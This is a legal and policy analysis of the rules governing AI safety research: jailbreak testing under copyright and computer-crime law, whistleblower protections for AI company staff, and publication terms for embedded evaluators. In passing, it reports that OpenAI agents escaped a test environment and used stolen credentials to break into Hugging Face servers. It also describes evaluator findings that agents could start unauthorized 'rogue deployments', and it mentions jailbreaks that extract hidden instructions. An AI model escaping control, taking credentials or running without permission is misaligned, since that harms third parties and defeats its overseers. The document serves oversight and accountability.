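NTIA agreed with her about accounts and rate limits but not about every jailbreak. It considered it circumvention to word a request so that a model reveals hidden instructions it was trained never to reveal, because the researcher obtains text that the model would withhold in the ordinary course of its operation. This is a plausible reading of the statute, and hidden instructions are more likely to be protected by copyright than a refused answer about medicine. The disagreement matters more to researchers who want to see how a company has instructed its model than to those who only want to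 measure the model's mistakes.

### What was stopping the research

The Register of Copyrights concluded that the companies' control of closed online services held researchers back "regardless of the prohibition on circumvention in section 1201". A company that dislikes a test can close the researcher's account, withdraw the model or alter it halfway through the study, and an exemption from copyright law would not prevent any of this.

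She tested the conclusion against the supporters' own examples. *Masterkey* left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiment because repeated jailbreak attempts led to suspension. It did not say that the researchers would have evaded the suspension if Section 1201 had allowed it. Midjourney banned Reid Southen during his work on copied images, but he opened two more accounts and finished the project. There was no evidence that the company had threatened him under Section 1201. The supporters' most important paper on safe harbors said that legal protection would not prevent suspensions.

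The Register's argument about the cause of the suspensions is hard to fault, but her treatment of the fear of liability is more open to question. The supporters said that possible liability had a chilling effect on research. She answered that they had not named any project abandoned because of Section 1201, and that vague fears mattered little when a lawsuit would probably fail. NTIA gave more credit to the researchers' statements. It also pointed out that breaking a contract may carry a lighter penalty than violating Section 1201, so removing the statutory threat could help even if the contract stayed in force.

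Both positions have some merit. People who drop an idea for a study rarely leave a record of it, and before October 2024 they had no official opinion to reassure them. However, the supporters did not produce even an anonymous example in several rounds of filings. They did offer as evidence that OpenAI, defending itself against a lawsuit by *The New York Times*, had described the newspaper's testing of its model as hacking. The Register found no clear connection between that accusation and Section 1201, but the accusation does show that a company may describe testing as hacking when the results are used against it.

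The refusal to grant an exemption may have helped researchers. The Register warned that an exemption could imply that similar work outside its terms was illegal, when it probably was not. A researcher facing a Section 1201 claim over a jailbreak can now quote the Register's analysis in court.

### What the decision leaves open

Researchers can quote the Register's analysis, but judges don't have to follow it, and she repeatedly limited it to the evidence before her. If the Librarian had granted an exemption, people who met its conditions would have had a legal defence for three years.

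The opinion also doesn't settle how the law treats AI that people run on their own equipment. The Register left out open-weight models, which anyone can download, because nobody had shown that Section 1201 was obstructing research on them. That seems right for a model such as Llama, which Meta supplies without a lock on the weights. But if a manufacturer builds a dosing assistant into a bedside monitor and encrypts the software, a researcher may have to decrypt it to examine it, and the statute expressly lists decryption as a form of circumvention. The researcher would then need an existing exemption that covers the work, such as the one for security research. NTIA asked the Register to read that exemption as covering at least some trustworthiness research, but she declined, partly because nobody had formally asked to expand it.

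Whether an AI model is a copyrighted work is also undecided. Section 1201 protects only locks on copyrighted works. If the numbers that make up a model do not qualify, the section would not cover a lock that guards only those numbers. The surrounding programs, such as the user interface, probably qualify.

The decision does not protect actual break-ins. The Register said that attacking a login system could violate Section 1201 "and, of course, other laws". She would also have had "significant reservations" about any exemption for work on someone else's servers without permission, because heavy testing costs the provider money and other people could abuse the exemption.

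### The 2027 cycle

The Register encouraged researchers to return with better evidence in the next round, which is now under way. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), petitions were due on 24 August 2026, and on 28 October the Office published a notice grouping the requests into ten classes. Supporters must file evidence by 7 December 2026 and opponents by 22 February 2027, with replies due on 22 March. The new exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

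Gayed (2026) describes six of the ten classes in an investment newsletter article, *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*. They cover captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, video games (two classes) and repair, and none is about AI research. Gayed does not name the other four, so an AI class may be among them. If not, researchers will probably have to wait for the following cycle, because the deadline for new petitions has passed.

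The Register intends to renew every existing exemption, including the one for security research, except the one for repairing medical devices. Device makers opposed that renewal, and the Office will consider it afresh. Gayed also quotes the Office as accepting that an exemption for text and data mining lets academic researchers break digital locks to compile AI training data. This helps people who build models for research, but does not permit them to test other people's models.

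### When does breaking the terms become a crime?

According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the CFAA prohibits obtaining information by intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. Almost any computer connected to the internet counts as protected. The statute leaves unclear who decides what is authorised. If authorisation depends on a website's terms, anyone who gives a false name on a site that requires real names may be committing a federal crime.

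Academics challenged that reading in *Sandvig v. Barr*. They wanted to create fictitious job seekers and employers on recruitment websites to test whether the sites' algorithms discriminated, but the sites' terms forbade false information. In March 2020, a federal district court in Washington, D.C., held that breaking a public website's terms in this way did not violate the CFAA. It then dismissed the case because the researchers had no reason to fear prosecution. Their project resembles an AI test more closely than most CFAA cases do, but other courts do not have to follow a district court's decision.

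In 2021, the Supreme Court decided a related case, *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had accepted money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He was allowed to use the database only for police work. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded his authorised access. A person does that by entering parts of a computer, such as files or databases, that are off limits to them, not by using permitted parts for a forbidden purpose. The majority compared this test to a gate that is either up or down. It said the government's broader reading would make it a crime for employees to read the news on a work computer against company policy.

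A researcher with a valid chatbot account has permission to access the service, since the company lets account holders send requests and receive answers. Under *Van Buren*, a purpose that the company dislikes does not turn permitted access into a crime. But the Court left open, in a footnote, whether only technical barriers can limit access or whether contracts can too. A company could therefore argue that its terms put part of the service off limits. That argument would be weak against a researcher who asked five hundred questions about fever medicine, because a ban on "unsolicited safety testing" restricts what users do with the service, not which parts of it they may enter. It would be stronger against someone who extracted the model's hidden instructions.

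### Carrying on after a ban

Legal risk increases once a company has told a particular person to stay out. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Power Ventures had users' permission to collect data from Facebook through their accounts, and it continued after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. The Ninth Circuit held that this continued access was unauthorised under the CFAA, Jones Day reports. The court also said that breaking a website's terms was not enough on its own for liability.

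This makes it legally risky for a researcher to open a new account after a suspension. The Register thought that doing so did not violate Section 1201, but her analysis did not cover the CFAA. An automatic suspension notice is less explicit than a lawyer's letter, and *Power Ventures* concerned a business rather than a study. Still, a researcher who continues after receiving such a letter can no longer use the best defence available, that the company had only a general rule and had never withdrawn that person's access.

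Companies continue to bring such claims. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a browser assistant that shopped on Amazon through customers' own accounts. Amazon complained that the assistant broke Amazon's terms and did not identify itself as an AI agent, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). A district court issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity in March 2026, but in August the Ninth Circuit held that Perplexity was unlikely to be liable because the users operated the tool and Perplexity itself did not access Amazon's computers. EFF, a digital rights group that had argued for this reading in a brief, welcomed the decision.

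The ruling offers little protection to AI testers. A researcher who sends requests to a chatbot, by hand or by script, is plainly the one accessing it. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the court did not decide whether the access was authorised, the question that matters for an uninvited test. The court also left open whether Amazon had met the CFAA's $5,000 loss requirement.

The loss requirement could make it hard for a company to sue over a small study. Answering several hundred questions costs a provider very little, although the cost of investigating the activity can also count toward the loss. Prosecutors do not always have to prove such a loss, but under a 2022 Justice Department policy, they should not bring charges over good-faith security research.

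If claims under both statutes fail, the company can still sue for breach of contract. LinkedIn failed to stop the data company hiQ under the CFAA at a preliminary stage, but a court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The company may also have to prove damage, however. Authors Alliance reports that X lost a contract claim against Bright Data, which had collected public posts, because X could not show any. A researcher who publishes a chatbot's wrong answers to medical questions may well damage the company's reputation, but the company would find it harder to show that the loss came from the breach of its terms rather than from the truth of the findings.

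## What may AI company employees disclose?

Employees of an AI company can read internal test logs without bypassing access controls, so copyright and computer-crime laws seldom prevent them from disclosing flaws. Their contracts and their employer's power to dismiss them are more common obstacles. Several US states and the European Union now override those contracts for some reports to the authorities. However, the newest US laws mainly concern catastrophes, so they may not cover a flaw that endangers one child at a time.

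### Why equity makes silence expensive to refuse

A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) usually continues after the job ends, but it leaves a former employee free to criticise the company using public information. A non-disparagement clause prohibits even that criticism. Companies often include one in a severance agreement, which offers a departing employee money in return for giving up legal claims and making further promises. The employee can normally refuse to sign and go without the money.

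AI companies give staff much of their pay in shares or similar units that "vest", meaning the employee earns them by staying for a set time. If the company can cancel vested units when a departing employee refuses to sign an exit agreement, the employee loses pay for work already done, possibly worth more than several years' salary.

Cancelling equity also spares the company from having to sue and prove its loss, as it would to collect damages for a broken promise. Instead, the former employee has to sue to get the equity back. Even without cancelling anything, a private company can pressure a critic. People who hold its units can often sell them only when the company arranges a sale, and it may be able to exclude the critic.

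### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's agreement for departing staff forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it. Anyone who declined to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, "likely worth millions of dollars" (Piper, quoted in Willison, 2024).

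Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to sign. The equity at stake was worth nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), an article arguing for stronger legal protection.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. In the reply, which Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces, he admitted that earlier exit documents had contained "a provision about potential equity cancellation" and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Piper then published a second article based on company documents, including papers from April 2023 with Altman's signature that gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel former employees' equity or keep them from selling it. In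 two cases that Vox reviewed, departing employees had seven days to decide whether to sign their exit documents. Altman's signature doesn't prove that he had noticed the clauses, but the papers show that the power to cancel equity was part of the legal structure of the company's equity rather than stray wording in an exit form.

On 23 May OpenAI told its former employees that, whether or not they had signed, it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI was also releasing most of them from their promise not to criticise it. The exceptions were those whom OpenAI had promised not to criticise in return.

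OpenAI kept its confidentiality terms. A former employee could now call the company reckless, but might still break an NDA by publishing the test log that led them to think so.

No one has shown that OpenAI ever cancelled a departing employee's units, and no one has counted the warnings its terms prevented. The lack of earlier complaints is weak evidence that the terms were harmless, because people who had signed could not mention the agreement without breaking it.

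### The "right to warn" letter and the SEC complaint

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little help, because those laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks the signatories feared involved no lawbreaking. Six of the 13 withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

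The signatories asked companies to give up agreements that prohibit criticism over risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They accepted that companies could protect trade secrets, but wanted employees to be free to go public without retaliation if the other channels had failed.

The next month *The Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, made them give up SEC rewards for useful tips, and contained a non-disparagement clause with no exception for reports to the SEC. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected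 disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers.

The complaint contains allegations, not findings. Taking worries about AI safety to the SEC, a financial regulator, made sense because it already had a rule against contracts of this kind and no AI regulator did.

### How finance limited gag clauses

Sayidali and colleagues recount that the collapse of the energy company Enron led Congress to strengthen protection for financial whistleblowers in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and that the 2008 financial crisis led it to do so again in the Dodd-Frank Act. Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted under Dodd-Frank in 2011, forbids anyone to take "any action to impede an individual from communicating directly with the Commission staff" about a possible breach of securities law. This expressly includes "enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement",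 with an exception for some information covered by a lawyer's duties to a client.

The SEC first enforced the rule against a confidentiality agreement in April 2015. KBR, an engineering and construction company, had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without approval from its legal department. The SEC knew of no case in which the statement had stopped an employee from reporting or KBR had tried to enforce it. KBR still paid a $130,000 penalty and added wording telling staff they could report to government agencies without its permission.

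Under Rule 21F-17, the SEC can act on the wording of a contract alone. This directly addresses the chilling effect, because people who have been frightened into silence rarely come forward to say so.

In January 2024 J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay $18 million over confidential releases that it had asked clients to sign. Between 2020 and 2023 it requested them from clients who received a credit or settlement of more than $1,000, and at least 362 signed. The release let them answer the SEC's questions but not contact the SEC on their own initiative. The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings. The rule also covers private companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 over severance agreements that made departing employees give up SEC rewards. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI used the same term.

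Rule 21F-17 protects communication with the SEC, but a company can still enforce an NDA against an employee who gives documents to a newspaper or posts them online. The report must also concern a possible breach of securities law. An employee worried about a dosing error would need some reason to think, for example, that the company had misled investors about the product's safety.

### Three dismissals in 2026

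Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In July, the company had disclosed an incident in which a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

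*The Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals on 1 October, and the researchers published a letter on 8 October. OpenAI defended itself the next day, saying its investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) adds that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not give specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

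The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni explain in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that Wang had permission to use the account for recruiting and had asked for the access to end, but the IT department failed to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.

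Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and checked with his managers throughout. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. They deny leaking information about a new model to the news site The Information.

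OpenAI has not published the evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The letter accepts that Korbak and Balesni communicated extensively with people outside OpenAI and that Wang opened the email, but the two sides disagree about whether company rules allowed these actions. Korbak and colleagues write that policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time", whereas OpenAI calls its policies clear.

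The three researchers say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. The researchers have just lost their jobs, so they are not neutral witnesses, but the fear would be understandable. An employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it, and may decide it is safest to tell outside evaluators as little as possible. The letter asks OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

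### California's protection for safety staff

Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has protected some AI workers who report very large risks. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that train AI models with the most computing power. The law gives its main protection to a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include a catastrophe that has happened, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and theft of a model's weights that leads to harm.

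The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this definition could cover everyone who works on information security, or only a small safety team. The definition does not include contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models. It also does not mention former employees, whom OpenAI's exit agreements restrained.

A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. For the risk to be catastrophic, a single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute to the harm in one of three ways:

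- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude many risks. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, and neither would a cyberattack that a human directed, however large. The death toll of something that has never happened is also hard to estimate, and employees who are unsure whether a risk meets the threshold may say nothing.

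The employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. A developer may not make or enforce a contract that prevents such a report. SB 53 does not declare these contracts void, but a company would have great difficulty enforcing a term the law forbids. The NDA still applies if the employee goes to a journalist. The law also does not list outside evaluators as recipients, so it would probably not have protected Korbak's conversations with METR, though it could protect concerns he raised with a manager.

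SB 53 also makes it easier to win a retaliation case. An employee must show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. This could matter a great deal when the two sides disagree about the reason for a dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and that the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections. An employee in that position would find retaliation very hard to prove without access to the company's internal discussions.

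The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, a trivial sum for a large AI company, but a court can also award the employee damages and legal fees.

California's general whistleblower law protects all employees, not only safety staff, who report a suspected violation of any law to the government or a manager. SB 53 expanded the list of violations they can report. For example, it requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A company that breaks its own framework therefore breaks the law, and any employee who reports the breach is protected.

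### New York, Illinois and Connecticut

New York's law on frontier AI has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Yet workers in New York may have better protection than those in California, because the state's general whistleblower statute, section 740 of its Labor Law, protects people who report illegal conduct or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The Institute for Law & AI reads the statute as covering significant harm to even one person. It also protects former employees and individual contractors. Workers may report to a manager or a public body, but must try to warn the employer first except in emergencies and some other cases.

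Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois enacted an AI safety law on 6 July 2026, effective 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* closely follows California's law in defining covered employee and catastrophic risk. Developers may not prevent covered employees from reporting, or retaliate against them for doing so. The act requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly summaries for directors. California's SB 53 already requires the same, although Davis Wright Tremaine cites the channel as the reason it considers the Illinois act stronger.

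Illinois workers can rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act when they report less catastrophic flaws. Since January 2025, it has protected good-faith reports to public bodies about substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, even if the employer has broken no law.

Connecticut's act takes effect in stages from 1 October 2026 (Faegre Drinker, *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation*, 2026). It too protects employees whose responsibilities include catastrophic risks, but it treats contracts somewhat differently. A frontier developer may not have any rule, policy or contract that allows it to dismiss, discipline or penalise such an employee for reporting a danger (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Cancelling someone's equity looks like a penalty, so the wording seems to fit a clause like OpenAI's. But it might not help a former employee who merely criticised the company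 in public. Large developers must also set up an internal reporting process by 1 January 2027 (Ogletree Deakins).

None of these state AI laws protects outside researchers who find flaws.

### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give workers across the United States a common standard. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. His office argues that restrictive severance terms and NDAs discourage people from reporting to the federal government, and lists 22 organisations that support the bill.

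The bill has made little progress. Legisletter's *S. 1792* still listed it in committee in June 2026. That month Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment was still awaiting a vote when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in late August, and they thought it gave the protections their best chance of becoming law.

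The bill would protect workers who report violations of federal law related to AI, security failures that could let someone steal the technology, or any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Federal employees have worked under a similar standard for decades, and courts have not required them to show a looming catastrophe. Workers could report to Congress, the Justice Department, other federal authorities or a manager. Those who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay. The bill would also make waivers of these rights unenforceable and prevent companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration.

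Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face break-in to illustrate the gap in current law. If an OpenAI employee had foreseen the break-in and warned the government, it is unclear whether any law would have protected them.

### The European Union

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. It protects a much wider group than the American AI laws do, including former workers, contractors, job applicants and shareholders, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation for the report. To be protected, whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and that it concerns a breach of EU law, which includes conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules. They can report inside the company or to a public authority, and the European Commission's AI Office has run an anonymous channel for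 such reports since November 2025.

The directive can also protect someone who publishes if the authorities have not acted within a set period, usually three months, or if the person reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public. Contracts cannot waive these rights. However, each member state puts the directive into effect through its own laws, so a researcher employed in San Francisco probably couldn't use it to challenge a dismissal there.

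| Law | Who has protection | Which risks count | Who may receive the report | Contrary contract terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Catastrophic risks; breaches of the state's frontier AI rules | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues with authority to act | Forbidden |
| New York, general law | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | Illegal conduct; substantial and specific public dangers | Managers, public bodies | No specific ban; retaliation is unlawful |
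| Illinois, from January 2027 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Catastrophic risks; breaches of the act | Authorities, internal channel | Developers may not prevent reports |
| Connecticut, in stages from October 2026 | Employees responsible for catastrophic risks; whistleblowers under existing state law | Catastrophic risks; matters covered by existing state law | Authorities, internal process at large developers | Forbidden if they allow punishment |
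| Federal bill, not law in August 2026 | Employees; also contractors in the defence-bill version | Breaches of federal AI-related law; security failures; substantial and specific dangers | Congress, federal authorities, managers | Unenforceable |
| EU directive and AI Act | Workers, former workers, contractors and others | Breaches of EU law | Internal channels, authorities; the public in some cases | Unenforceable |

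### Would a report of the dosing error qualify?

Suppose an employee reads a test log in which the chatbot recommended an overdose of children's fever medicine. Managers have seen the log and done nothing, and the employee wants to send it to a public health agency.

SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic risk would not apply. The chatbot has not helped anyone build a weapon, committed a crime on its own or escaped control. Even if the flaw poisoned several hundred children over a year, the injuries would not be a single incident, because they would happen in separate homes on separate days. The AI provisions in Illinois and Connecticut would probably not protect the employee either, for the same reasons.

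In California the employee would have to rely on the general whistleblower law and identify a suspected violation. If the company advertised its chatbot as reliable on children's medicines while its own tests showed otherwise, the employee might reasonably suspect a breach of consumer protection law. If the company had made no such claim, the danger to the child would be the same, but the employee would find it much harder to say which law the company had broken.

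A New York employee would have a much better case, since an overdose is a specific danger to health and the managers already know about it. Illinois's general law should also cover the report, and the federal bill would too if Congress passed it. In the EU, the answer would depend on whether the employee had reason to suspect a breach, which would be easier to show for a product sold as a medical device than for a general chatbot that answers medical questions.

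All of this applies to an employee who goes to an authority. Parents are the people who most need to know about the error, but none of the American laws in the table protects an employee who posts the log online to warn them. EU law might protect such a post if the employee reasonably believed that the flaw breached EU law and that children were in imminent danger.

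## What may hired evaluators and business customers publish?

Evaluators who work inside an AI company can read some of the same logs and documents as its employees. Because they come to report, they usually negotiate more freedom to publish than employees have. Under Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2026 agreements, evaluators can publish most of their conclusions, but the company can remove much of the evidence behind them. Hospitals and other business customers sign ordinary purchase contracts, which outsiders seldom see.

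### Why evaluators accept secrecy

Until recently, outside testers often received a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, thinks this is too late. According to its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face much earlier in development, so tests of a finished model could not have caught the break-in. Some risks also depend on how a company supervises its unreleased models, which a tester cannot learn by questioning the final one.

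Companies are reluctant to open their training records and internal systems without some control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows the material to evaluators, who share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

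METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, made a bargain of this kind with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. The companies gave it more direct access and more editorial independence than earlier outside evaluators had received, and each approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without the company's permission, but could not yet have made them very hard to stop. An outsider with only a public chatbot account could hardly have investigated this.

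### Which contract terms matter most?

Suppose an evaluator tests an unreleased chatbot, finds that it recommends triple the correct dose of fever medicine for children, and traces the error to faulty training data. A veto lets the company block the report entirely. A right to review the report in advance only lets it point out mistakes and prepare a reply, and the evaluator still decides what to publish. A right of redaction lets the company remove passages, such as the description of the training data, so that readers have to take the explanation on trust. A right to delay publication gives the company time to correct the error, but if it releases the chatbot before the report comes out, parents will use it without a warning.

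Other terms affect the evaluation before any report is written. An evaluator whose contract covers only cyberattacks has little reason to ask about medicines, and may not be allowed to. The company may also choose which evaluators it admits and which employees they can question. Payment, or a right to end the arrangement at any time, adds to the pressure on evaluators to soften their findings.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed

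In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to the company. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. The evaluators would be "embedded", meaning they would work inside the company.

Anthropic announced in October that a METR team had begun work under these terms. Its six members use Anthropic's equipment and workspace, and the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026), but it cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting firm. Evaluators other than METR get less access and narrower rights to publish.

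OpenAI followed in November with four agreements, described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The other terms vary by agreement.

A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine the company's control over them (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Among evaluators' stays at AI companies, this is the longest whose length is public. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of its publishing terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless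 OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to examine OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this arrangement is "not comparable" to employee-like access. OpenAI approves each participating staff member and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

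METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publish some findings as it goes. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Limits on publication |
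|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Employee-like access for six people | Redactions, but no veto |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Versions of the model and monitoring records from that run | Redactions and possible delay |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Attempts by models to escape control | Selected models, training records and researchers for four months | Redactions and possible delay; conditions on using what employees say |
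| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models and selected tests for six weeks | Redactions and possible delay; no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal workings of models during training | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's own software | Redactions and possible delay |

None of OpenAI's four assessments covers everyday errors such as a wrong dose of medicine. If Transluce noticed one in an internal-only model, it could include the error in the unredacted report it will give to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it could not publish the result. Parents would be in no danger while the model stayed inside the company. It is less clear what Transluce could say about those tests if OpenAI then released the model without correcting the error.

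### What METR could publish about Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic shows how much redactions can matter. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

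The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. The estimate was rough, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Its main measurement gave 1.9, but including models from all developers lowered this to 1.4.

Because it could read private documents, METR also found that Anthropic had been more confident in public than in private. In its public August risk report, the company said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that it was plausible the company had exceeded that level. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. Still, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private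 indicators, and "roughly two" would have described the evidence better than "less than two".

Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for catastrophic risk from automated R&D. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that this risk was low for the company's mid-July models, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR was able to disagree with its host in public, but the review came out on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it assessed. That was too late for readers to question how Anthropic was using those models at the time.

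Readers also could not check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable aim, especially in a report about how quickly AI is advancing. But much of the missing evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together, so readers who have only the conclusion cannot tell whether another interpretation would fit better.

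METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures are a valuable safeguard, because without them readers might think that the published evidence was all there was. The safeguard is limited, however, because METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what had been removed.

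Redactions allowed only for a narrow purpose can therefore still remove most of a report's evidence. The work began two months before Anthropic announced employee-like access, so later reports may be written under different terms.

Redactions had mattered less in an earlier evaluation. METR's 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 left out some details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background about an interim report, according to Lucas Sato of METR. None of these omissions affected the conclusions. Deeper access in the later evaluation may explain part of the difference, since evaluators who see more secrets have more to leave out.

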